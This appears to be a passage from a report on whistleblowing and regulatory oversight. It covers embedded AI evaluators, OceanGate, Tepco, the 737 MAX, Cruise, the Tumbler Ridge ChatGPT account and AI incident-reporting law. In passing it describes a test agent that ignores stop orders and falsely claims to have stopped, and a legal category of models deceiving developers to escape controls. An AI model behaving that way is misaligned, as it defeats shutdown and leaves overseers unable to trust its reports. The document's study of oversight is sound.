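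Embedded assessors might have helped at OpenAI before the attack. With access to incident records, they could have learned of the alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff let the test continue. They could also have asked why the agents had been online in May, if somebody had recorded the sighting or told them about it. If managers did not respond, the assessors could have gone to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee would have had a source of information other than the executives it oversees, which is probably the proposal's greatest benefit. But the attack lasted only a few days, so the assessors would have needed to escalate at once instead of waiting for a quarterly report.

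The proposal seems less likely to have helped the three researchers. Its whistleblowing protections are meant to let evaluators report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. The developer's employees also need protection when they answer an evaluator's questions. The agreement between the developer and the evaluator could state what staff may share, require a record of what they do share, and forbid punishment for honest answers within those limits. The company could also use the record to prove a real breach.

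The order of escalation also matters in such a dispute. Under the proposal, evaluators first approach the senior employee responsible for safety. By Korbak's account, OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. If METR had wanted to object to losing its main contact, it would have needed to start with the board instead.

Companies reasonably worry about secrets, because evaluators who work among their staff will overhear things unrelated to safety and might later join a competitor. The proposal suggests company-managed laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Evaluators who spend years with the same people may also become too friendly to criticise them, so the proposal suggests rotating evaluators or having colleagues elsewhere review their findings. Rotation is difficult while few organisations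 can do the work, and each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's pilot

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an embedded review team with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September, Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would provide it too.

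About two weeks later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the administration and AI companies. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding". Koch, Turner and Scorah report that one of the four commitments was to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. By their count, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed.

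Koch, Turner and Scorah argue that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. The commitment, as they describe it, lets a company partner with an evaluator and still give it a narrow scope, a few days of access and a report full of redactions. In that case, the accord would have done nothing for an employee whose concern lay outside the scope. Its main advantage was speed, since companies could act on it without waiting for Congress. Some law is also moving toward outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety rules.

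The researchers' letter had warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and on 16 November it announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR's inclusion shows that OpenAI did not end their work together.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, and that it appeared much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot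 as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge. The pilot can fulfil the accord and still fall short of the pledge, because the accord asked for much less. A company that had made both promises could keep the weaker one and let people forget the other.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for several points where a concern can get lost, including scope, disputes between the company and its assessors, conversations with employees, and publication. The rules on conversations matter most for someone in Ruth's position. She would be much more likely to mention her six runs if an assessor could speak to her without a manager in the room, and if she knew beforehand that the company could not treat her answer as a leak.

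## Reporting to an agency as an individual

An agency that gets a letter from an employee often starts with only the letter, while an assessor who works inside a company can ask for a log and talk to the engineer who keeps it. The agency's staff have to work out what the employee means, whether the law lets them act, and how to question her company without exposing her.

### The path of a report

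Agencies differ, but most reports need to get through these steps:

| Step | What the reporter should supply | What the agency must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | What happened, when, in which product and version, and a safe way to reach her | Record the report, give it a number, and store her name apart from the evidence |
| Jurisdiction | Her employer, her job, where she works, and any law she thinks the company broke | Decide whether its laws cover the hazard and, separately, whether they protect her |
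| Referral | A list of other agencies she has told, and permission to share the report | Send it to someone whose job is to read it, and check that it arrived |
| Technical assessment | Logs, test methods, and names of people who could confirm them | Understand the evidence and, if possible, repeat the test |
| Contact with the company | A warning about details that would identify her | Demand records before anyone can alter them, without revealing the source |
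| Action | The date by which harm could occur | Inspect, order changes, fine the company or warn the public |
| Reply | New facts as they emerge | Tell her what it did, or that it has dropped the matter |

Ruth left her logs out of her letter to the state agency, so its staff could have decided whether they had jurisdiction but would have had no evidence to assess. She should have asked a lawyer whether she could attach the records of the six runs, the model's version number and the exact instructions she gave it. She should also have warned the agency that only her team had seen those records, because quoting them to the company would point to her as the source.

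### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a small company in Everett, Washington, built the Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. The hull was a carbon-fibre tube glued to titanium ends. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected the vessel and wrote a critical report. The viewport's manufacturer had certified it only to 1,000 metres. Lochridge had repeatedly asked for documents on the hull's strength, and he wanted a specialist firm to check the hull and its glued joints for hidden flaws. He also objected to chief executive Stockton Rush's plan to test the hull at full depth with people inside.

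On 19 January Rush discussed the report with Lochridge for two hours. Rush understood the concern but overruled it. *OceanGate Titan*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes him as saying that Lochridge's idea of the correct way was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge shortly afterwards and gave him ten minutes to clear his desk.

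On 6 February Lochridge sent his report and dismissal letter to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OSHA enforces the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers from punishing seamen for reporting safety problems. It therefore had to decide why OceanGate had fired Lochridge, while any decision about whether the Titan was safe would have to come from the Coast Guard.

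The emails between Lochridge and OSHA, which the Coast Guard later published, document the complaint almost day by day. An investigator interviewed him on 8 February, went on leave, and wrote on 23 February to ask whether he had worked as a "seaman". Lochridge answered within half an hour. OSHA had taken 17 days to ask this question about his job, and had his warning about the viewport throughout.

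On 26 February the investigator emailed the Coast Guard a copy of the retaliation complaint "for your information". He addressed it to someone who no longer monitored such cases. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), a forensic search established that this person never received it, although other OSHA emails to the same address arrived and were forwarded to the right colleague. The investigator had not asked for an inspection or a reply, so nobody at OSHA had a reason to notice the lack of a response. On 7 March he told Lochridge that the Coast Guard "has also been notified". Lochridge never contacted the Coast Guard himself about the hull, and after that message he had little reason to.

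Meanwhile, OceanGate kept testing:

| Date in 2018 | The complaint | The submersible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Lochridge writes to OSHA | OceanGate begins tests in the water |
| 25–26 June | OceanGate sues Lochridge | The Titan reaches 4,000 metres with nobody aboard |
| 29 August | The investigator tells Lochridge he has not actively started on the case | Dives with people aboard have been going on since 1 August |
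| 12–13 December | OSHA closes the case | Rush dives alone to 3,939 metres |

OceanGate's lawyer had threatened the lawsuit in March. The investigator recognised it as a SLAPP, a suit meant to silence a critic through the cost of defending it. Washington State had no law against such suits between 2015, when its supreme court struck down the old one, and 2021. OceanGate accused Lochridge, among other things, of breaking his confidentiality agreement by giving information to OSHA. By his account, the company also threatened to accuse him of immigration fraud unless he paid it, dropped his complaint and had every copy of his inspection report destroyed.

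OSHA's staff planned to treat the lawsuit as further retaliation, though a government lawyer wrote that the company's version of the facts gave "some pause". The investigator had a backlog of older cases. In October he asked for a transcript of the January meeting, which he called crucial. In November Lochridge agreed to drop the complaint in return for an end to the lawsuit. He said he and his wife wanted the ordeal to be over.

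Before closing the case, OSHA insisted on a clause that left Lochridge free to give information to government investigators, but none were asking him for any. In August 2019 OSHA sent the Coast Guard two lists of cases. One listed the OceanGate case as open, and the other listed it as settled. The case looked finished, and the Coast Guard took no action on it.

The first hull cracked in 2019, and OceanGate built another. On 18 June 2023 the second hull imploded near the Titanic, killing Rush and the four people with him. The Coast Guard's board called the lack of a timely OSHA investigation and the poor communication between the agencies a "missed opportunity". The board thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic dives.

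The board was right to say only "might". Lochridge had inspected the first hull, not the one that failed. The Coast Guard would have had to act under rules for submersibles that the board found inadequate, and the Titan was unregistered and dived in international waters. Still, an inquiry in 2018 would have put the company under scrutiny before it carried passengers to the wreck. The concern was unusable at OSHA, which lacked the authority to act on the hazard, and the one attempt to pass it on failed.

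OSHA could have sent the inspection report to the Coast Guard on the day it arrived, whether or not Lochridge counted as a seaman, and phoned a week later to check that someone had read it. GeekWire reports that the board recommended that the two agencies make a new agreement on following up whistleblowers' reports. Someone reporting a hazard can write to both agencies themselves. ISHN's *Whisleblower probe finds cargo firm retaliated against seaman who reported safety concerns* (2023) reports that a Maersk seaman lost his job after taking safety concerns straight to the Coast Guard in December 2020, and that OSHA ruled the company had broken the law. The ruling came two and a half years after his report, so even a successful retaliation case is too slow to deal with a hazard.

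### Kei Sugaoka and the reactor inspections

Lochridge's warning never received a technical assessment. Kei Sugaoka's did, but the regulator gave his name to the company he had accused.

Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector, had worked at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for General Electric, a supplier to the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco). On 3 July 2000 he wrote to Japan's nuclear regulator and gave his real name and address. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) says he reported that Tepco had falsified records about cracks in a reactor's shroud, a steel cylinder around the core. The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan’s Nuclear Collusion* (2011) instead mentions a cracked steam dryer, another part inside the reactor, and points out that exposure could have forced Tepco to make costly repairs.

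Japan had just passed a law to protect people who reported nuclear operators to the regulator, and officials said the whistleblower's letter was the first such letter, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Informed sources told The Japan Times that the regulator gave Tepco his name in late 2000 anyway, against government policy. According to The New York Times, nobody in the industry would hire him afterwards.

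The agency tried to check the allegations, but sources cited in Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* said that it could not confirm them at first because Tepco had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment. It is unclear whether Tepco did this before or after it learned who had complained. Either way, when an agency asks a company about one part in one reactor, it reveals which records matter. The agency could have hidden both the source and the target by demanding the inspection records of several plants at once.

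Staying in touch with Sugaoka was one important thing the regulator did right, and he gave it a further tip. In 2002, about two years after his letter, the matter became public and Tepco admitted the facts. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, reported the agency's finding that Tepco had falsified records at 13 of its 17 reactors. The agency maintained that the plants were safe, but it relied on Tepco's own calculations. It had the authority to demand the truth about the cracks but apparently lacked the means to assess their danger itself.

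Other companies then came forward. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reports that Tohoku Electric had failed to report cracks found in 1988, and that Tepco disclosed further cases from inspections by Hitachi and Toshiba. A man's letter about a single reactor had led to the discovery of an industry-wide practice, so agencies have good reason to pursue reports that look minor.

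Japan's current regulator handled a similar report more carefully. In February 2025 someone told it that Chubu Electric had picked out data that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The regulator questioned the company repeatedly from May, and in December Chubu confirmed the misconduct. The regulator normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept these confidential, partly to protect the whistleblower, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. On 7 January 2026 it announced that it was halting the review Chubu needed to restart two reactors, and it ordered an inspection of the company's headquarters (van Evert, 2026, *Japanese nuclear power company falsified earthquake data*).

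That took eleven months. The regulator could wait that long because the reactors could not restart without its approval. An agency that received a report about an AI model already on sale would have to weigh the safety of the person who made the report against the safety of the model's users.

### A receiver that cannot punish

American aviation deals with the fear of exposure by sending reports to an organisation with no power over the people who write them. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington. Another airline had already learned of the same danger and warned its own pilots, but it had no system for warning other pilots, according to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which publishes *CALLBACK*. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system, and NASA has run it since 1976. *NASA seeks input on aviation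 safety program*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's reason for having NASA run it, which was that the FAA's enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

A report goes through the system like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened on a form.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may telephone the reporter with questions.
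3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date.
4. If they see a hazard, they alert the FAA or another body that can investigate it.
5. They add the anonymous account to a public database.

The stamped slip is valuable because it comes with limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it still records the violation but waives the penalty. To qualify, the reporter must have filed within ten days, broken the rule by accident, and had no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards reports of those with the names attached.

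The system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in the first part of 2025, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a charter-flight safety foundation. That is equivalent to about 132,000 a year, well above the total of just over 100,000 that NASA expected for 2023.

ASRS reports are good evidence that a hazard exists, but these figures are a poor measure of how common it is or how safe flying is. People choose whether to report, and the immunity skews the sample towards incidents in which the reporter may have broken a rule. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency does not verify what people write. A rise in reports could mean more danger or more willingness to report. NASA called the 2023 numbers a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right,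 but NASA could as easily have presented a fall as good news. ACSF had the same problem with its much smaller programme. Its monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and it could not tell how much of the fall came from the seasons, safer flying or people reporting less.

A similar system for AI could have collected the May 2026 sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet. Its reports would be harder to keep anonymous, because only five people might know of an unusual test result, whereas thousands of pilots fly the same routes in the same aircraft. Immunity from a regulator would also protect AI researchers less than it protects pilots. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the FAA controls, but a researcher mostly fears being fired by her employer, which NASA's slip would not prevent. The system suits reports of odd events better than dissent, because once analysts have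 removed the sender's name, they cannot go back to her when the company disputes what she wrote.

### Who would receive a report about AI

California's SB 53 names the state's attorney general as a recipient for reports of catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch say the office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, and argue that the state government has almost no such expertise. They cite a survey of frontier developers' employees by Koch's organisation, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it. They do not say how many people replied, and employees who answer a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful. But staff who expect an agency not to understand them will not report to it, even if it is able to understand them.

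One expert could read Ruth's logs, but checking them would take many test runs. If her agent really ignores the order to stop in 3 percent of runs, an agency that repeated the test 20 times would have a 54 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need 99 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. It would also need the same version of the model, which only the company could supply if the model were unreleased. An agency that tried the public product a few times and closed the case would repeat the mistake of Microsoft's security staff, who sent Shane Jones elsewhere.

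SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymous totals of employees' reports every year from January 2027, so the first official count is not yet due. Employees report to the attorney general, while developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a company described an incident as minor and an employee described it as grave, the two offices would have to compare reports to discover the discrepancy.

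The European Union's AI Office has a more developed intake system. At the end of November 2025, it launched a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to AI companies, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. They can also receive progress updates and answer follow-up questions without giving a name, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. This spares them the choice Sugaoka faced between signing his letter and losing contact with the regulator. People who work outside the EU can use the tool too, as AIWI confirms.

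Companies and members of the public have separate channels. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, a deployer can complain about the developer of its model, but it must identify itself and sign a form. It gets a reference number, so it can at least prove that the complaint arrived.

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technical specialists, but they have many jobs besides assessing whistleblowers' reports. The Commission has not made clear how many people read the reports sent through the tool. AI CERTs (2026), a training company and not an authority on the subject, reported early in the year that no figures on the tool's use had been published. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether insiders trust the tool or whether any report has led to an investigation.

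An American who takes a concern about AI to a federal agency has to fit it to laws Congress wrote for other purposes, such as stopping companies from deceiving consumers or investors. The Federal Trade Commission, to which Jones wrote, and the Securities and Exchange Commission publish yearly totals of the complaints they receive. These totals include subjects as varied as identity theft and insider trading, so readers cannot tell from them how many people warned about dangerous AI.

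The federal government's technical expertise is elsewhere, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests advanced models, but the department described its work with developers as voluntary when it renamed the centre in June 2025. The centre might be able to confirm Ruth's six runs, but it could not order a recall. The trade commission could pursue a company for lying about the runs, though it might need the centre to establish that they happened. A report like hers would therefore depend on the same kind of referral that failed between OSHA and the Coast Guard.

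## What regulators learn from the companies they oversee

Few employees write to an agency, so most of what a regulator knows about a product comes from its maker. The company's staff run the tests, write the safety assessments and decide what goes into briefings for the regulator. In some industries they also approve parts of the product on the regulator's behalf, an arrangement known as delegated oversight.

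The case for delegation is mostly practical. The people who best understand a new flight-control system are usually its designers, who work for the manufacturer. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate committee in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all its certification work itself. The results had also been good. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in an exemplary safety record. Only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the United States in more than ten years.

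A regulator can ask only about what it has heard of, so if a company describes a new system as a small change to an old one, the regulator's experts may never look at it. A company employee who acts for the regulator answers to both organisations, but only the company decides on their pay and promotion.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so software called MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose back down. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

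Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, high-speed turns, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review calls that version "relatively benign". In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, so MCAS could now tilt the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing also dropped the requirement for a second signal, from a sensor that measured the force of the turn, so one bad sensor was enough to set MCAS off.

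Boeing had decided three years earlier how to describe MCAS to outsiders. In minutes from June 2013, employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to present MCAS to others as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moved the stabiliser. Training was expensive, and Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million an aircraft if that proved impossible.

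Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the team had recommended keeping the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that the team's manager seemed to have accepted the whole plan, including the part about Speed Trim. They also conceded that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing gave the FAA some documents that called MCAS new. Boeing therefore partly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, but described it in a way that gave the agency's engineers little reason to study it. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation found that the engineers did not make it an area of emphasis.

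In a report of June 2020, the inspector general also found that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents about the stronger version. Some FAA staff knew of it anyway:

| Part of the FAA | Its job | Did it know that Boeing had strengthened MCAS? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test staff | Fly the aircraft and judge how it handles | Yes |
| Certification engineers | Review the design and the safety assessments | Key engineers said they did not |
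| Staff who approve pilot training | Decide what pilots must learn before they fly it | They said they did not |

The FAA shares the blame for this, because its test staff could have told their colleagues, though they may have assumed that Boeing already had. The international panel concluded that information about MCAS was so fragmented, and spread among such disconnected groups, that it was hard for anyone to recognise what the system could do. The panel believed that the FAA, given the full details, would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual design question. That paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

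The training staff had a particular reason to want these details, because Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. Mark Forkner, then Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the request on 30 March. A revision of Boeing's internal requirements for MCAS, dated the same day, recorded the test pilot's "catastrophic" simulator result.

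Forkner may not have known how much MCAS had changed until it surprised him in a simulator in November 2016. He then wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct the record with the FAA, and airline pilots flew without knowing that MCAS existed. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year. The committee's staff found it hard to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone or had used poor judgement.

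### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Boeing's authorized representatives, employees the company appointed to check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf, were supposed to catch such problems. One of them approved the 2013 plan to present MCAS as part of Speed Trim. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data, the two faults at the centre of both crashes. His colleagues dismissed some of the concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly, and he did not tell the FAA.

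That concern was downgraded inside Boeing and not forwarded to the FAA, although the representative's job allowed him to report it directly. Fear may explain some of this reluctance. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39 percent of the representatives who replied perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Most did not perceive such pressure, but the FAA relied on each representative for particular systems, so even a silent minority could leave large gaps in what the agency learned. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the international panel also found evidence of undue pressure and thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the agency's "limited involvement" left it unable to properly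 assess Boeing's proposals for MCAS.

A representative who did go to the FAA could not be sure of support there. Several career officials gave the House committee examples of FAA managers overruling the agency's own experts and siding with Boeing on designs the experts considered unsafe. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from February 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues kept quiet. The staff answered after two crashes and a year of bad publicity, which probably made them more pessimistic than they would have been in 2016.

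### What Congress changed in 2020

Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the simulator result. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft had complied with the rules, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review explains how a compliant aircraft can still be dangerous. As systems grow more complex, they interact in ways that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, so a regulator that checks a design against a list will miss hazards that are not on it.

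The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, still lets manufacturers' employees act for the FAA but tried to improve the flow of information. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about a new airliner, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA approves each employee who acts for it and must provide them with FAA advisers. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work can face civil penalties. The law also extended federal whistleblower protection in aviation to manufacturers' employees.

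The duty to disclose is probably the most useful of these changes, because the manufacturer no longer decides whether a function like MCAS is worth mentioning. The protections for representatives have worked less well. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised how its representatives were managed, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them.

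The 2019 international review suggested looking for ways to make the delegation process less bureaucratic so that communication between the company and the FAA would not be stifled, but it took no position on whether delegation was desirable. Direct phone calls between test pilots and FAA engineers may be more useful than additional paperwork.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Boeing's regulators missed a change that few people outside the company could have explained. Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, only needed to tell its regulators what one of its cars had done the night before.

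On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. According to the firm's January 2024 report, more than 100 employees knew that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators and city officials on 3 October. The employees who attended the meetings also knew, but none of them mentioned it. They planned to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, but in several meetings a poor internet connection probably kept the officials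 from seeing the end clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issued Cruise's driverless permits, maintained that the video it saw stopped before the car pulled over. It learned of the dragging from another agency and received the complete video on 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to mislead anyone. Cruise was paying for the investigation, so a reader might discount that last conclusion. The plan to show the video does support it, since employees who wanted to conceal the dragging would not have brought the footage. But a bad connection cannot explain why Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety agency also left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

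| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 and a deferred prosecution agreement |

The fines come to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

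The information had spread quickly and widely inside Cruise, but the few people who spoke for the company did not pass all of it on. Other employees had no way to know what had been left out, and could reasonably assume that the regulators had seen the video. If the company had sent the file with one written sentence and copied the engineers who had studied the crash, any of them could have noticed the omission.

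### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but the company did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before shooting herself.

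The Wall Street Journal revealed that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Summaries of its report disagree about who decided not to. According to Fortune (2026), the employees themselves decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management, while The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says leaders overruled some employees who had recommended alerting the police.

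OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if there was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. Some threshold is necessary. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them write about violence because they are working on a novel, are angry, or want to know how a crime happened. Reporting them all would send armed officers to many harmless people and produce more tips than the police could follow up. The dispute is about where OpenAI set the threshold and who applied it.

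People who were at the school filed thirty lawsuits on 2 September 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Sam Altman approved the decision.

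OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. The statements that Bond quotes do not address whether the investigators recommended calling the police. The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. The emails from June 2025 could settle both points. OpenAI did not pass the employees' concern to the police at the time. For now, "overruled" is the most likely label for what happened to that concern inside the company, though this rests on press summaries and untested allegations.

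### What OpenAI changed after the shooting

Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. On 26 February, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to him that OpenAI had made its reporting criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack may never discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

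O'Leary dated some of this work to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. Global News repeatedly asked the company when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI already had the new criteria in December, for example, it held an account that met them, and by reviewing old cases it could have given the name to the police two months before the attack. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and pass on any that met the new standard. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this.

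Reviewing old cases takes much less work than the original screening, since staff have already picked out the accounts. It ought to be routine whenever a company decides that its threshold was too high.

Altman apologised to the town in April. On 21 September, British Columbia sued him and OpenAI in San Francisco to recover its costs and to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had taken no meaningful steps since the apology (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it remained committed to working with governments and the police. Sharma also said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI has told the police about both accounts,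 but without the conversations the provincial government cannot judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision under the old rule.

Canadians disagree about the remedy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) favours making companies disclose their practices over making them report more users. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic, objects that proposals to restrict access to chatbots do not specify what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. A law could partly satisfy both by requiring companies to publish their threshold for referring users, the number of accounts their staff reviewed, the number staff wanted to refer and the number the company referred. Comparing the last two numbers would show how often managers overrule reviewers and would not require anyone to read private conversations.

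### What AI companies must report

California and the European Union now require AI developers to report some incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes the duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Receiver |
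|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A loss of control that kills or injures; a catastrophic risk that comes true; access to model weights that leads to death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Any such incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
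| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The AI Office |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | The AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The AI Office |

A large developer that fails to report under SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The EU code calls for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports have to cover the root cause and the chain of events.

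Nearly all these triggers apply only after something has gone badly wrong. If the agent that Ruth tested places a cancelled drug order and a patient dies, her company probably has to report it in both places, but if a nurse spots the order in time, it probably has to report it in neither. The six test runs that predicted the error would be reportable in California only if the agent's false claim to have stopped was a deception that made a catastrophe materially more likely, which is hard to argue about a pharmacy. A company can therefore comply fully with the law and send the regulator nothing until a patient is hurt.

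The Tumbler Ridge account would not have qualified either, even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025. The 24-hour rule applies only to the listed kinds of incident, and none of them includes a person telling a chatbot about shooting people.

### Models that never leave the company

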